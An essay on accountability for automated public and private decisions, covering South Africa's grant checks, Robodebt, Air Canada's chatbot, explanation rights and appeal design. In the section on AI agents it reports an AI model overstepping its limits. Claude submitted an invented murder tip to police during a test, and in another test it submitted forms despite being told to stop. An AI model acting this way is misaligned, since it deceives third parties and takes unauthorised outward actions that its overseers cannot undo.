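Judge Twala's judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) describes two automated checks on grant applicants. One looks for the applicant's name in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. The other adds up the money paid into the applicant's bank account that month. If the total is above R624, the applicant gets no grant, whatever the money was for. If the two checks disagree, the bank check prevails.

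Suppose a woman's sister sends her R700 to buy medicine for their mother. A check of the woman's bank account counts the money as her income, and her grant stops. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, gives similar examples of temporary loans and money received on behalf of someone else.

Refusing a first application is a ruling, even if a computer does it. The monthly check on an existing recipient is more like an executive act, because her payments stop without anyone considering her case.

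The woman could appeal online within 90 days, but the regulations barred her from submitting any evidence that SASSA did not already have. She could not show the appeal tribunal her sister's message, so the tribunal would see the same R700. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, at the latest court hearing, the lawyer for the groups challenging the system said people lodge a million appeals a month and 99% fail. Those figures are from a lawyer's argument, not a court's finding. Even if they are right, they are poor evidence that the original refusals were correct, because an appeal that looks at the same data will usually produce the same answer.

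The two sides disagree about whether applicants are told enough. The government's lawyer said that applicants learn why they failed and can correct the relevant database. The Global Center on AI Governance, which took part in the case to assist the court, argued that people need "individualised, intelligible reasons", not just an online rejection. Judge Twala had already called it absurd to expect applicants to keep the government's own databases up to date.

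In January 2025 the judge declared both checks invalid. He accepted that a system this large needs protection against fraud, but found that the government was using the checks to exclude eligible people and save money. He ruled that only regular income counts, so the sister's R700 would not count. He also ordered SASSA to accept applications in person, and deleted the word "not" from the regulation so that people could bring new evidence on appeal.

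Nobody knows exactly how many people the checks wrongly excluded. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when new regulations made the bank check conclusive. But the same regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 and required people to apply online, so the checks cannot account for the whole fall. The campaigners cited a 2021 estimate that outdated employment records led to the rejection of 4.5 million of the 13 million eligible people, or about 35%. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable.

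SASSA also had trouble carrying out decisions in people's favour. Each month, between 10% and 15% of successful applicants did not receive the money.

The government's lawyer told the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026 that about 15 million people are on the system and that replacing automation with human processing would cause "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The lawyer accepted that outdated data could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have it corrected.

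The scale of the programme is a strong reason to use automated checks, but it does little to justify stopping payments over one unexplained deposit or refusing to look at new evidence. The government conceded in the High Court that the appeal was too narrow. It could not pay everyone until a person had reviewed their file, because if about 6.5 million of the 15 million currently get nothing, paying them all would cost about R2.4 billion a month. But SASSA could keep paying existing recipients for one more month while it asked about an unusual deposit. Each mistake would then cost the state R370, whereas a wrongly stopped grant can leave someone without food.

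Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that judgment was still pending on 25 November. The North Gauteng High Court had allowed an appeal against its whole order because it thought a partial appeal would cause unnecessary delay. In South Africa, an appeal normally suspends the order being appealed, so the people the checks had excluded were still waiting to benefit from the ruling 22 months after they won.

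### How Robodebt created debts that did not exist

Under Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, Australia's government demanded money back from people who had received benefits, sometimes years earlier. A computer compared the income they had reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency, with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Any large difference could trigger a demand.

The comparison was flawed because Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office generally had only a total for the year. If people did not explain the difference, the system divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as their fortnightly earnings.

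Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the second half. In this simplified example, she can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents. She reports all her earnings correctly.

| | What happened | After averaging |
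|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each of the first 13 fortnights | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings in each of the last 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due in each of the last 13 fortnights | A$500 | A$75 |
| Benefit she received in each of them | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$425 |
| Total debt | A$0 | A$5,525 |

Averaging assigns half her wages to months when she had no job, and the department then charges her for failing to report them. It could add a 10% penalty, which would bring her bill to A$6,077.50.

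Averaging can also hide a real debt. Suppose a man is on the same benefit all year, earns A$300 every second fortnight and reports none of it. He is overpaid by A$975, but his earnings average A$150 a fortnight, so the calculation shows that he owes nothing. The method is reliable only for people whose earnings hardly change, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

Before Robodebt, an official would often have asked the employer for payroll records before demanding repayment. The new system left this to the recipient, who might need payslips from a company that no longer existed. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the early letters did not give the number of the helpline set up for these cases. If someone did not reply, perhaps because the letter had gone to an old address, the system used their average income.

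Deanna Amato learned of her supposed debt when the government took her tax refund of about A$1,700. The government had never had a lawful basis for treating a person's failure to respond as proof of a debt. Amato sued, and in November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that averaged income could not prove she owed the money.

A deeming clause would not have helped, because an official holding the same averaged figure would have had no basis for the debt either.

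When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Some recipients had won appeals as early as 2017, because tribunal members saw that averaging did not prove a debt. Each successful appeal cancelled one debt. The department generally accepted those results but kept averaging other people's income.

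### AI agents that send, file and pay

The systems in these three cases took only the kinds of action they were designed to take. An *AI agent*, a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a payment system to complete tasks, chooses many of its own steps, so it may act in a way that nobody considered in advance.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story. One of the pages was a police site that asked the public for information. Claude filled in the form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the site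 had given no description of the killer.

Anthropic had authorised the test but not the false tip that Claude sent, which nobody had requested or clearly forbidden. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account that the instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying anything or sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

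A public official in the same position would have no power to act, because officials need a legal basis for what they do, not just the absence of a prohibition. Anthropic had instead given its agent a list of things not to do. Such a list works only if its author has thought of every harmful act, which is especially difficult when the agent will visit random websites. A list of permitted acts is safer, because the agent doesn't do anything that isn't on it. But it also makes the agent less useful, so a sensible compromise is to let an agent read freely but require specific permission before it sends anything to an outsider.

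The police could delete the tip once they knew about it, but they did not know for 81 days. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Claude had left the name and contact fields blank, so a suspicious officer would have had nobody to call. Without Anthropic's logs, the tip might have stayed in the records of a real murder case indefinitely.

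The harm was small because a filter had marked the email about the tip as spam, and the police never passed it to investigators. This was partly luck, since a spam filter could also stop a genuine tip. A better safeguard is that police staff examine tips before investigators use them. A tip remains only information as long as a person checks it before anyone questions a suspect. If the police had a second agent that read tips and opened inquiries automatically, officers could go to someone's home because of a tip that a model had invented.

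Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have been producing example content for its task, but the police received a first-person account of a sighting that wasn't marked as an example. In another test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step. Several times Claude submitted the form anyway. Anthropic attributed this to Claude expecting another confirmation page. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on someone else's website for the final check. The agent's own software can hold each outgoing message until a person or a separate program approves it.

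Anthropic has suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The company was well placed to investigate because it had built the model, run the test and kept the transcripts. A council that bought an agent from a supplier might have none of these advantages, but it would still be accountable for what the agent did to claimants.

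Suppose the housing benefit council gives its agent access to email, case files and payments. The agent reads that a claimant may have moved and stops her next payment. It also emails her landlord to ask when she left, and files a fraud referral with another department. An officer who spots the mistake the next morning can release the payment in a minute. She can also ask the other department to withdraw the referral, if she knows about it and nobody has acted on it. The email looked the least serious of the three steps but is the hardest to undo, because the officer can't make the landlord forget that the council thought his tenant had gone.

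### When acting first is defensible

A bank cannot wait for a hearing before it blocks a transfer of a customer's savings to a known scammer, because the money would be gone by then. A ride-hailing company that receives a report that a driver assaulted a passenger has good reason to suspend him while it investigates. In both cases, waiting risks serious, irreversible harm, and the loss caused by acting is usually smaller and easier to repair.

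Courts have long accepted this reasoning. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the US Supreme Court held that a city could seize and destroy rotten food without a prior hearing, because people might eat it in the meantime and an owner whose food was good could sue for its value afterwards. American courts now usually weigh the interests on each side and the risk of error, using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976).

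The usual conditions for acting before a ruling are that the body has legal authority, the matter is urgent, the measure has a time limit, somebody can reverse it, and a prompt review follows.

The authority for an automated act must exist beforehand in a law or a valid contract, and it should specify who may do what and on what grounds. For example, British regulations let councils suspend housing benefit when a question arises about entitlement. A general power to run a benefits system is not enough, nor is the software's ability to perform the act.

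A matter is urgent only if waiting for an answer would cause harm. Suspected theft in progress usually qualifies. A low average rating rarely does, because it develops over many trips, and a company that has watched it fall for weeks can spend a few days asking the driver about it.

The time limit matters because the cost of a freeze grows while its benefit stays much the same. Suppose a bank freezes 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are being used for fraud. If the freeze prevents a loss of £1,000 on each of those 100, it saves £100,000. The other 900 customers have done nothing wrong. If being without their money costs them £10 a day each, the freeze costs innocent people £9,000 a day and does more harm than good after 11 days. The daily cost would probably rise as people missed rent payments, and the bank would probably underestimate it because its customers bear it.

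British payment law sets a time limit of this kind. Since October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has been able to delay an outgoing payment, but generally for no more than four business days after receiving the order. The bank must normally tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the customer needs to do. The rule lets a bank's software stop a payment immediately but gives the bank a deadline to act.

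Whether an automated action can be reversed depends on the person's situation as well as on the system. A bank can unfreeze an account in seconds, which leaves a customer with savings roughly where she was, but a customer without savings may already have missed a shift because she could not buy petrol. An organization that acts before anyone has ruled should therefore be ready to pay for the consequences of a mistake as well as restore access to the money, and it should be slower to act against people who have nothing to fall back on.

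In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York officials had suspended a harness racing trainer for 15 days after a drug test on one of his horses. The US Supreme Court held that they could suspend him before a hearing, because the test gave them good grounds and the state had an interest in honest races. But the law did not guarantee him a prompt hearing afterwards, and it allowed officials up to 30 days after a hearing to decide. He could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it, so the court held that the state had treated him unlawfully.

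The table applies these conditions to the three schemes, with Uber's two kinds of deactivation in separate columns.

| Condition | Uber: suspected fraud | Uber: low ratings | South African grant | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | No, according to the Dutch regulator | No, according to the Dutch regulator | Regulations that the High Court held invalid | None for debts based on averaging |
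| Urgency | Plausible | Weak | Some, since the state may struggle to recover wrong payments | None, as the payments were often years old |
| Time limit | Usually brief, according to Uber | None for permanent removal | The next monthly check, which may repeat the mistake | None |
| Reversible | Access is, but lost fares are not | Access is, but lost fares are not | Back pay is possible, but only after a month without food money | Refunds, often years later |
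| Prompt review | Drivers knew too little to use one | Drivers knew too little to use one | An appeal without new evidence | An appeal, for those who could still find payslips |

Uber's fraud suspensions come closest to being defensible. Fraud can continue while a company investigates, and a short suspension would limit the harm to an honest driver. Uber would have had a much better argument if it had told each driver which trips looked suspicious and had someone review the case within a day or two. The government had no such argument for Robodebt, because it could have waited a few more weeks to collect the alleged debts while it asked employers for payroll records.

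Automation makes prompt review harder. A program can suspend 10,000 people in an hour. If the agency's staff can review 200 cases a day, the last person will wait 50 working days, even though the rules promise everyone a quick review. The agency could cap the number of suspensions at what its staff can handle, but it might then have to let real fraud continue. It could also make each suspension expire automatically unless an official renews it with reasons. The agency would then lose money from a backlog instead of the suspended people, so it would have a strong incentive to clear it.

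## The accountability and appeal each kind of output needs

If nobody renews a suspension before it expires, the claimant's housing benefit starts again. Restarting the payments doesn't correct the memo that cast doubt on her claim, give her a ruling on her entitlement or refund the fee her bank charged when her rent payment bounced. She needs a different remedy for each, because careless advice, a wrong ruling and an unjustified act harm people in different ways.

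| | Opinion | Ruling | Executive act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Whoever offers the advice | The body with the power to rule | The body that acts, or lets software act for it |
| For what | Taking reasonable care and disclosing the grounds | Reaching the right result by a fair process | Having authority to act, and the consequences |
| To whom | People who rely on the advice | The person the ruling binds | The people the act harms |
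| Main remedy | A correction, and compensation for losses | An appeal that can replace the ruling | Reversal, and repair of the losses |

In every column, a person or an organisation is accountable. Software has no money to pay compensation and no position to lose, so making it responsible would leave the claimant with nobody to pursue.

### Who pays for careless advice

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, bereaved passengers could travel first and apply for a reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the chatbot linked to a page with the correct rule, that the airline does not reduce fares after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within a week, and spent months asking for a partial refund.

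*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Moffatt did not have to check the linked page, since a customer has no reason to trust one part of a company's site more than another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in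 damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Small claims decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, giving no information about how its chatbot worked and failing to produce the contract terms it relied on. The standard was reasonable care, so a company that could show it had tested its chatbot on common questions might win a similar case. It would still be responsible for what the chatbot said, because the tribunal based that responsibility only on whose website it was.

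A company might try to avoid liability with a disclaimer. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), the leading English case on careless statements, a bank escaped liability because it had given a credit reference "without responsibility". A warning that answers may be wrong is reasonable on a general-purpose chatbot, but much less so on a council's benefits page, where the chatbot's whole purpose is to help people decide whether to apply.

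Explaining what the advice is based on would protect people better than a disclaimer. If a chatbot tells someone that she can't get housing benefit, it should name the rule and the facts it has assumed, for example that she has more than £16,000 in savings. She can then notice if an assumption is wrong.

In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update it. An update helps future customers but not those who have already received the wrong answer. A company that keeps its chat logs can look for these people and write to them. Moffatt, the customer in this case, had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Many people would not have one, so a public body should let users download a copy of the conversation.

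Compensation fits some losses better than others. Moffatt had paid too much and could get the difference back. If a council's chatbot wrongly discourages someone from claiming a benefit, she needs the council to backdate her claim to the day she asked, as far as the law allows. If the chatbot wrongly tells her that she qualifies, the council generally cannot pay a benefit that the law does not give her, and she may have to ask the ombudsman to recommend a payment instead.

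The claimant cannot use negligent misrepresentation against the model's memo to the housing officer, because the claimant never relied on it. The supplier may be liable to the council under their contract, but the claimant has to challenge the ruling.

### What someone needs to contest a ruling

In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) set out what makes an automated government decision contestable, meaning that people can challenge it effectively. They wrote it after a workshop with officials, technology companies and advocates. They say an agency should tell the public before it adopts a system, so that people can object before it harms anyone. The agency should also tell each person that software helped to decide their case, and this notice must be detailed enough for them to know what they have to prove.

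A person bound by a decision also needs a real chance to be heard. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stopped someone's welfare payments, and held that the hearing must suit the "capacities and circumstances" of the people being heard. An online form that accepts only certain documents may fail that test for someone with no computer or an unusual tenancy.

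Landau and colleagues add that the software's criteria must not replace the legal ones. If the law covers care based on "medical necessity" and a program checks for five signs of it, the patient must be able to argue that a sixth sign also shows medical necessity. Otherwise the programmers have replaced the legal standard with their own, and an appeal that applied the same five signs would not correct this.

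They also want agencies to be able to reproduce a challenged decision by getting the same output from the same inputs. This is hard with a language model, because it can give different answers to the same question and its supplier may have replaced it by the time of the appeal. The council should therefore keep the version number, the settings, the documents the model read and the memo itself. The tribunal can use these records to establish what happened, but it still has to work out the correct decision.

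*Moffatt* shows why written reasons are valuable. The tribunal set out its calculations, which contain two errors. The tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, which adds up to C$10 more than the total the tribunal used. It also made a C$10 addition error that overstated one of the reduced fares. By the tribunal's own figures, Moffatt should have received C$670.88 in damages, C$20 more than the award. Nobody could have noticed these errors if the tribunal had announced only the final amount.

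### What four laws give the person

Reasons can also contain too little detail to be useful. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The firm told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it disclosed suggested that her credit was good, which could not explain the refusal.

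Her case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The judges held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data in an automated decision. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the firm to disclose the formula and the value it gave to each factor. The judges thought that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand them. A company must still explain its calculation, even if it is complicated. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result.

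A council could explain a refusal in the same way. If it wrote "You would have qualified if your new tenancy had started by 5 December", the claimant would know which document to send. If the model missed the tenancy, the explanation "You would have qualified if you earned £40 a week less" may also be true, but it would not help the claimant correct the mistake. The organisation chooses which comparison to give, so it should have to cover the facts the person is most likely to dispute.

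Companies often reply that their method is a trade secret, as SCHUFA did. Darapaneni and colleagues note that after this judgment the company cannot decide for itself whether it can keep the method secret. A regulator or court weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act is wider in one respect, because it covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output even if a person made the final choice. It entitles people to clear explanations of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" (quoted in Douglas, 2025, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*), but not to have anyone reconsider the decision. The claimant whose careful officer read a memo would learn what part the memo played, but would need an ordinary appeal to challenge the decision.

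Douglas doubts that such explanations can reliably support an appeal. Nobody can trace how a complex model reached its answer, so an explanation produced afterwards is only an approximation and may be wrong. He would therefore limit full automation to models simple enough to interpret. His objection is serious where an appeal body considers only whether the system reasoned properly. It matters less in a merits appeal, where nobody has to establish how the model went wrong. Even there, a wrong explanation could lead the claimant to spend months collecting proof of her income when the dispute was about her address.

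Huq explains that Article 22C of the UK GDPR lets people get information about a significant automated decision, make representations about it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The right to contest does not by itself provide an independent judge, so a council that decides a housing benefit claim may reconsider its own decision. The tribunal is a stronger safeguard for the claimant, but asking the council to look again could be much quicker.

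Colorado's law gives an organisation 30 days after an adverse decision to describe the decision and the technology's role in it, as the law firm Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains. The person affected may correct factual errors in her data, but the organisation need not correct opinions, predictions or scores. If it refuses her request for human review, she cannot sue under this law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give the organisation 60 days to fix the problem before taking action.

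The state's rules may make enforcement easier. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports that the attorney general adopted them on 19 November. The rules presume that an AI score or recommendation influenced a decision if the employer's staff looked at it before or while deciding. The employer then has to prove otherwise, which is fair because it has the evidence of how its staff work.

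According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), an August draft of the rules had more detailed requirements for the reviewer, who would have had to be independent of the original decision-maker where feasible and protected from pressure by managers. The draft also presumed that review was commercially reasonable where someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as housing. These are sensible conditions for any system of review. Independence matters because a close colleague of the original decision-maker, with the same targets, is unlikely to reach a different answer.

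| | EU GDPR | EU AI Act, Article 86 | UK GDPR, Article 22C | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | How the system actually used her data | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Information about the decision | The decision and the technology's role, within 30 days |
| Chance to respond | She can give her view | None | She can make representations | She can correct factual data |
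| Human review | Yes, for decisions based on contract or consent; otherwise the authorising law must provide safeguards | None | Yes | If commercially reasonable |
| After careful human involvement | Usually lost | Kept | Lost | Kept, if the output influenced the result |

None of these rights guarantees a correct decision. They are most useful to someone who has an independent appeal, because they help her find out what to argue. A job applicant usually has no such appeal. An explanation will rarely get her the job, though it may satisfy her curiosity or reveal discrimination she can sue over.

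### Undoing an executive act

A claimant has no right of appeal against a suspension of housing benefit. Until the council makes a ruling, judicial review may be her only way to challenge the suspension in court. That is expensive for someone whose income has just stopped, so the council should have to justify the suspension as soon as she objects.

The council should first prove its authority by identifying the legal power it used and the fact that triggered the suspension, and by producing a record of who allowed the software to suspend people on that ground. The council should carry the burden of proof because it holds the logs, whereas the claimant would have to prove that no good reason existed. Robodebt wrongly made people disprove their debts. If the council can't produce this evidence within a few days, it should restart the payments while it looks.

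When the council reverses a decision, it has to change the status code and also send a correction to everyone the software told that the claimant was under suspicion, such as a landlord or another department. It can do this only if it logged every message.

Restoring the losses is harder. Suppose the council wrongly withholds £180 a week for six weeks. It owes her £1,080, but paying that sum late will not refund her bank charges or recover a flat she has lost. In judicial review, an English court can order payments to resume while the case continues, and it can quash the suspension. It does not award damages just because the council acted unlawfully. She needs a separate ground for compensation, such as negligence, a breach of her human rights or a breach of data protection law.

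A council could avoid much of this litigation by paying a fixed amount for each week of wrongful suspension, without asking for proof of loss. Some claimants would get too much and others too little, and those who lost their homes would still need to claim more. But most losses are too small to be worth proving, and paying by the week would give the council a reason to review suspensions quickly.

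### Responsibility from prediction to execution

When one system writes the memo, drafts the letter and stops the payment, it can be difficult to identify what went wrong and who should answer for it. Darapaneni and colleagues divide responsibility among four stages:

- *Prediction.* The model estimates that the claimant has moved. The model's owner and the council answer for whether such predictions are accurate and fair.
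- *Recommendation.* The memo proposes refusing her. Whoever runs the system and whoever set its goal answer for its grounds, for instance whether it used a characteristic that the law forbids.
- *Decision.* The officer adopts the memo. She and the people who gave her the power answer for whether she exercised judgement and was really able to say no.
- *Execution.* The software stops the payment. The council answers for whether it had authority and can undo the act.

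Predictions and recommendations are both opinions in the sense used here, but separating them is useful because a correct prediction can support a bad recommendation. For example, a system might correctly predict that a claimant has moved, but wrongly recommend stopping benefits the claimant is still entitled to.

They illustrate the stages with an imaginary lender. Its AI agent reads customers' accounts and proposes which ones to freeze, and an employee reviews about 300 proposals a day. The agent isn't told customers' sex but guesses it from their names. In invented data with a planted bias, the agent took adverse action against customers it believed were women six percentage points more often than against those it believed were men with the same credit risk. It misjudged the sex of 902 of 6,000 customers, and 314 of those faced adverse action. An audit that used only customers' true sex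 would overlook a man who lost access to his account because the agent took him for a woman.

The fault lies in the AI agent's recommendation. The reviewer sees one plausible proposal at a time and can't notice a pattern across thousands of accounts, so disciplining her would change nothing. The lender has to examine the agent's reasons for what it recommends.

Responsibility changes when the stages of recommending, deciding and executing merge. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that if a bank adopts a credit score without exercising judgement, as in SCHUFA, whoever answers for the score also answers for the decision. If an agent recommends, decides and executes, the organisation that gave it the task answers for all three. An employee who approves the agent's proposals by reflex does not take on that responsibility. Darapaneni and colleagues describe this employee as a "moral crumple zone",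 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they could not control.

They acknowledge that no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that deploys an agent and an employee who reviews its work. Their account is persuasive about the employee but incomplete about the bank. If responsibility moved entirely to the credit agency, a bank could avoid it by thinking less about its own decisions. The bank chose to rely on the score, so it should be accountable along with the agency.

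Merging the stages also leaves less evidence of what went wrong. If a system reads a file and stops a payment without producing a memo, nobody can tell whether it misjudged the facts, misapplied the rule or exceeded its authority. A council that automates the whole sequence should make the software record its prediction, recommendation and decision separately, even if no officer reads them at the time.

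### How much to check before acting

Good remedies reduce the harm of a mistake, but a check beforehand can prevent it. American courts decide how much checking fairness requires with the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without a hearing. He could have had one afterwards, but people typically waited more than a year for the result. The Supreme Court weighed:

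- how much the person stands to lose;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it wrongly, and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk;
- the government's interests, including what the safeguard would cost.

The court decided that Eldridge had no right to an earlier hearing. It reasoned that disability benefits, unlike the welfare payments in *Goldberg*, did not depend on financial need, and that decisions about them usually relied on standard medical reports. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and that his family slept in one bed after their furniture was repossessed.

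Housing benefit is closer to *Goldberg*, because people get it only if they have little money. The second factor depends on the dispute. An officer can settle a tenancy's start date from a document, but she would usually need to hear from two people to decide whether they live as a couple.

Suppose a council's software ends 10,000 people's benefits, and 500 of the terminations are wrong. Of the 500 people affected, 50 appeal and 40 win. An officer could instead check every case beforehand, at £30 each, and catch 300 of the 500 mistakes.

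| | Appeals only | Prior check, then appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong terminations | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly terminated people who appeal | 50 | 20 |
| Mistakes corrected on appeal | 40 | 16 |
| Mistakes that remain | 460 | 184 |
| Cost of checking | £0 | £300,000 |

The check prevents 300 mistakes at £1,000 each. In general, it is worth its cost if

*cost per check < error rate × share of errors caught × harm per error*

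With these figures, a £30 check costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent (0.05 × 0.6 × harm) whenever a wrong termination does more than £1,000 of harm. Six weeks of lost benefit at £180 a week already exceeds that, before counting an eviction. If only 1% of terminations were wrong, preventing each mistake would cost £5,000, and the council might do better to check only the riskier cases.

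The calculation leaves out some costs. Officers will sometimes halt a termination that was correct, and the council will then pay money it does not owe. Appeals cost money too, so preventing mistakes saves some of the £300,000. More seriously, the council pays for the check, while claimants bear most of the harm from not having one. A council that considered only its own budget would skip the check even when it was clearly worthwhile, which is a good reason for a court or legislature to set the requirement.

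Soon after the *Mathews* decision, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised its test for valuing hearings mainly by their accuracy. A woman whom the council accuses of hiding a partner may want to answer in person, even if checking her file would be just as reliable, but the test gives no weight to that wish.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

The assumption that a tenth of people appeal and 80% win is close to the figures for Medicare Advantage, the private health plans at issue in the UnitedHealth lawsuit. According to KFF, an American health research group, these insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals and won at least partly in 81.7% of those appeals. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not software was involved.

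Appeals overturned about 306,000 refusals, fewer than one in ten. If the refusals that nobody appealed had been just as likely to be overturned, appeals would have reversed another 2.3 million. That estimate is probably far too high, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Some people also win by sending documents the insurer had not seen, and in those cases the original refusal may have been reasonable.

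An independent audit gives a better idea of the error rate. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported on a sample of refusals from one week in June 2019 by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers, and found that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, about 416,000 of the 2023 refusals would have been wrong. Nobody knows how many of these were among the 306,000 that appeals overturned, and the audit covered a different year and set of insurers. But the comparison suggests that the 81.7% success rate is a poor guide to the refusals nobody appealed.

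Appeals elsewhere overturn far fewer decisions. KFF found that people with plans from HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims for in-network care in 2023, and insurers upheld 56% of the refusals that people appealed. South Africa's grant appeals, which excluded new evidence, almost never succeeded, according to the applicants' lawyer. A low success rate can therefore mean either that the original decisions were good or that the appeal process was useless.

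Landau and colleagues say that people on low incomes seldom challenge decisions because few can afford a lawyer, free legal services have little capacity, and the paperwork takes time away from work or caring for relatives. They recommend that agencies monitor challenges, since a high rate may mean the system is faulty. This is sensible, but a low rate doesn't show that the system works, so agencies also need to audit a random sample of the decisions that nobody challenged.

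AI could make appealing easier by helping people write to the tribunal, but this would have limits. In the invented example, 375 of the 500 wrongly terminated people would have to appeal for the tribunal to correct 300 mistakes, the number the prior check prevents. If three-quarters of all terminated people appealed, the tribunal would get 7,500 cases. Clear explanations would reduce that number, because people who could see that the decision was right would have less reason to appeal.

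A council can use the appeals it already receives to find other people affected by the same error. If several people who won their appeals had two tenancies in the same month, the council should search for everyone else in that position and correct their cases too. Robodebt's administrators did not do this after losing individual appeals. A law could require this search after a successful appeal against an automated decision, and the search would reach some of the 460 people who would otherwise get nothing.

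### Whether an AI may hear the appeal

An AI system could reconsider a case like the Bromley claimant's in minutes instead of years, and it would have no colleague's work to defend. But an AI cannot provide the human intervention that some laws guarantee. Colorado's August draft went further and would have barred the human reviewer from using any automated decision-making technology.

A second model is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it gets 5% of files wrong and its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, it will repeat about 25 of the first model's 500 errors. A copy of the first model reading the same files could repeat nearly all of them. Even a very different model cannot find a tenancy agreement that the council never put in the file, so somebody has to ask the claimant for it.

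A reasonable compromise is to let software uphold appeals but not dismiss them. The council could run an independent model over every termination, including those nobody has appealed, and restore benefit where the mistake is clear. A person would decide the rest. This would help people who never appeal, which no tribunal can do. It would also produce some wrong payments, and people would learn which phrases get benefit restored, so the council would need to check a sample of the successful cases.

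For now, a person should decide the final appeal. A claimant whom software has already ruled against needs someone who can question the council, hear her answer and reject how the system framed her case, even though better models will make fewer mistakes. This argument is weaker for disputes about arithmetic, because anyone can check the result.

### How far a reviewer should defer

On a merits appeal, the tribunal has to make its own decision and owes no deference to the original one, as the Upper Tribunal held in the Bromley case. The tribunal hearing the appeal may treat a model's output as evidence, but it should be careful about how much weight it gives to a high accuracy rate.

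In the invented example, the software is right 95% of the time. Suppose a tenth of the people it wrongly terminated appeal, but only one in a hundred of those it correctly terminated do. The tribunal receives 50 appeals against wrong decisions and 95 against correct ones. About a third of the decisions it sees are wrong, so a judge who assumed that 95% of them were right would be far too confident in the software.

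Statistics are more useful in judicial review, where a court may have to consider whether an agency should have relied on a system at all. Caputo proposes "deference to audit", under which American courts would defer to an agency only if it had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. The agency would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. One audit could support thousands of decisions, so courts would not have to re-examine the model in every case.

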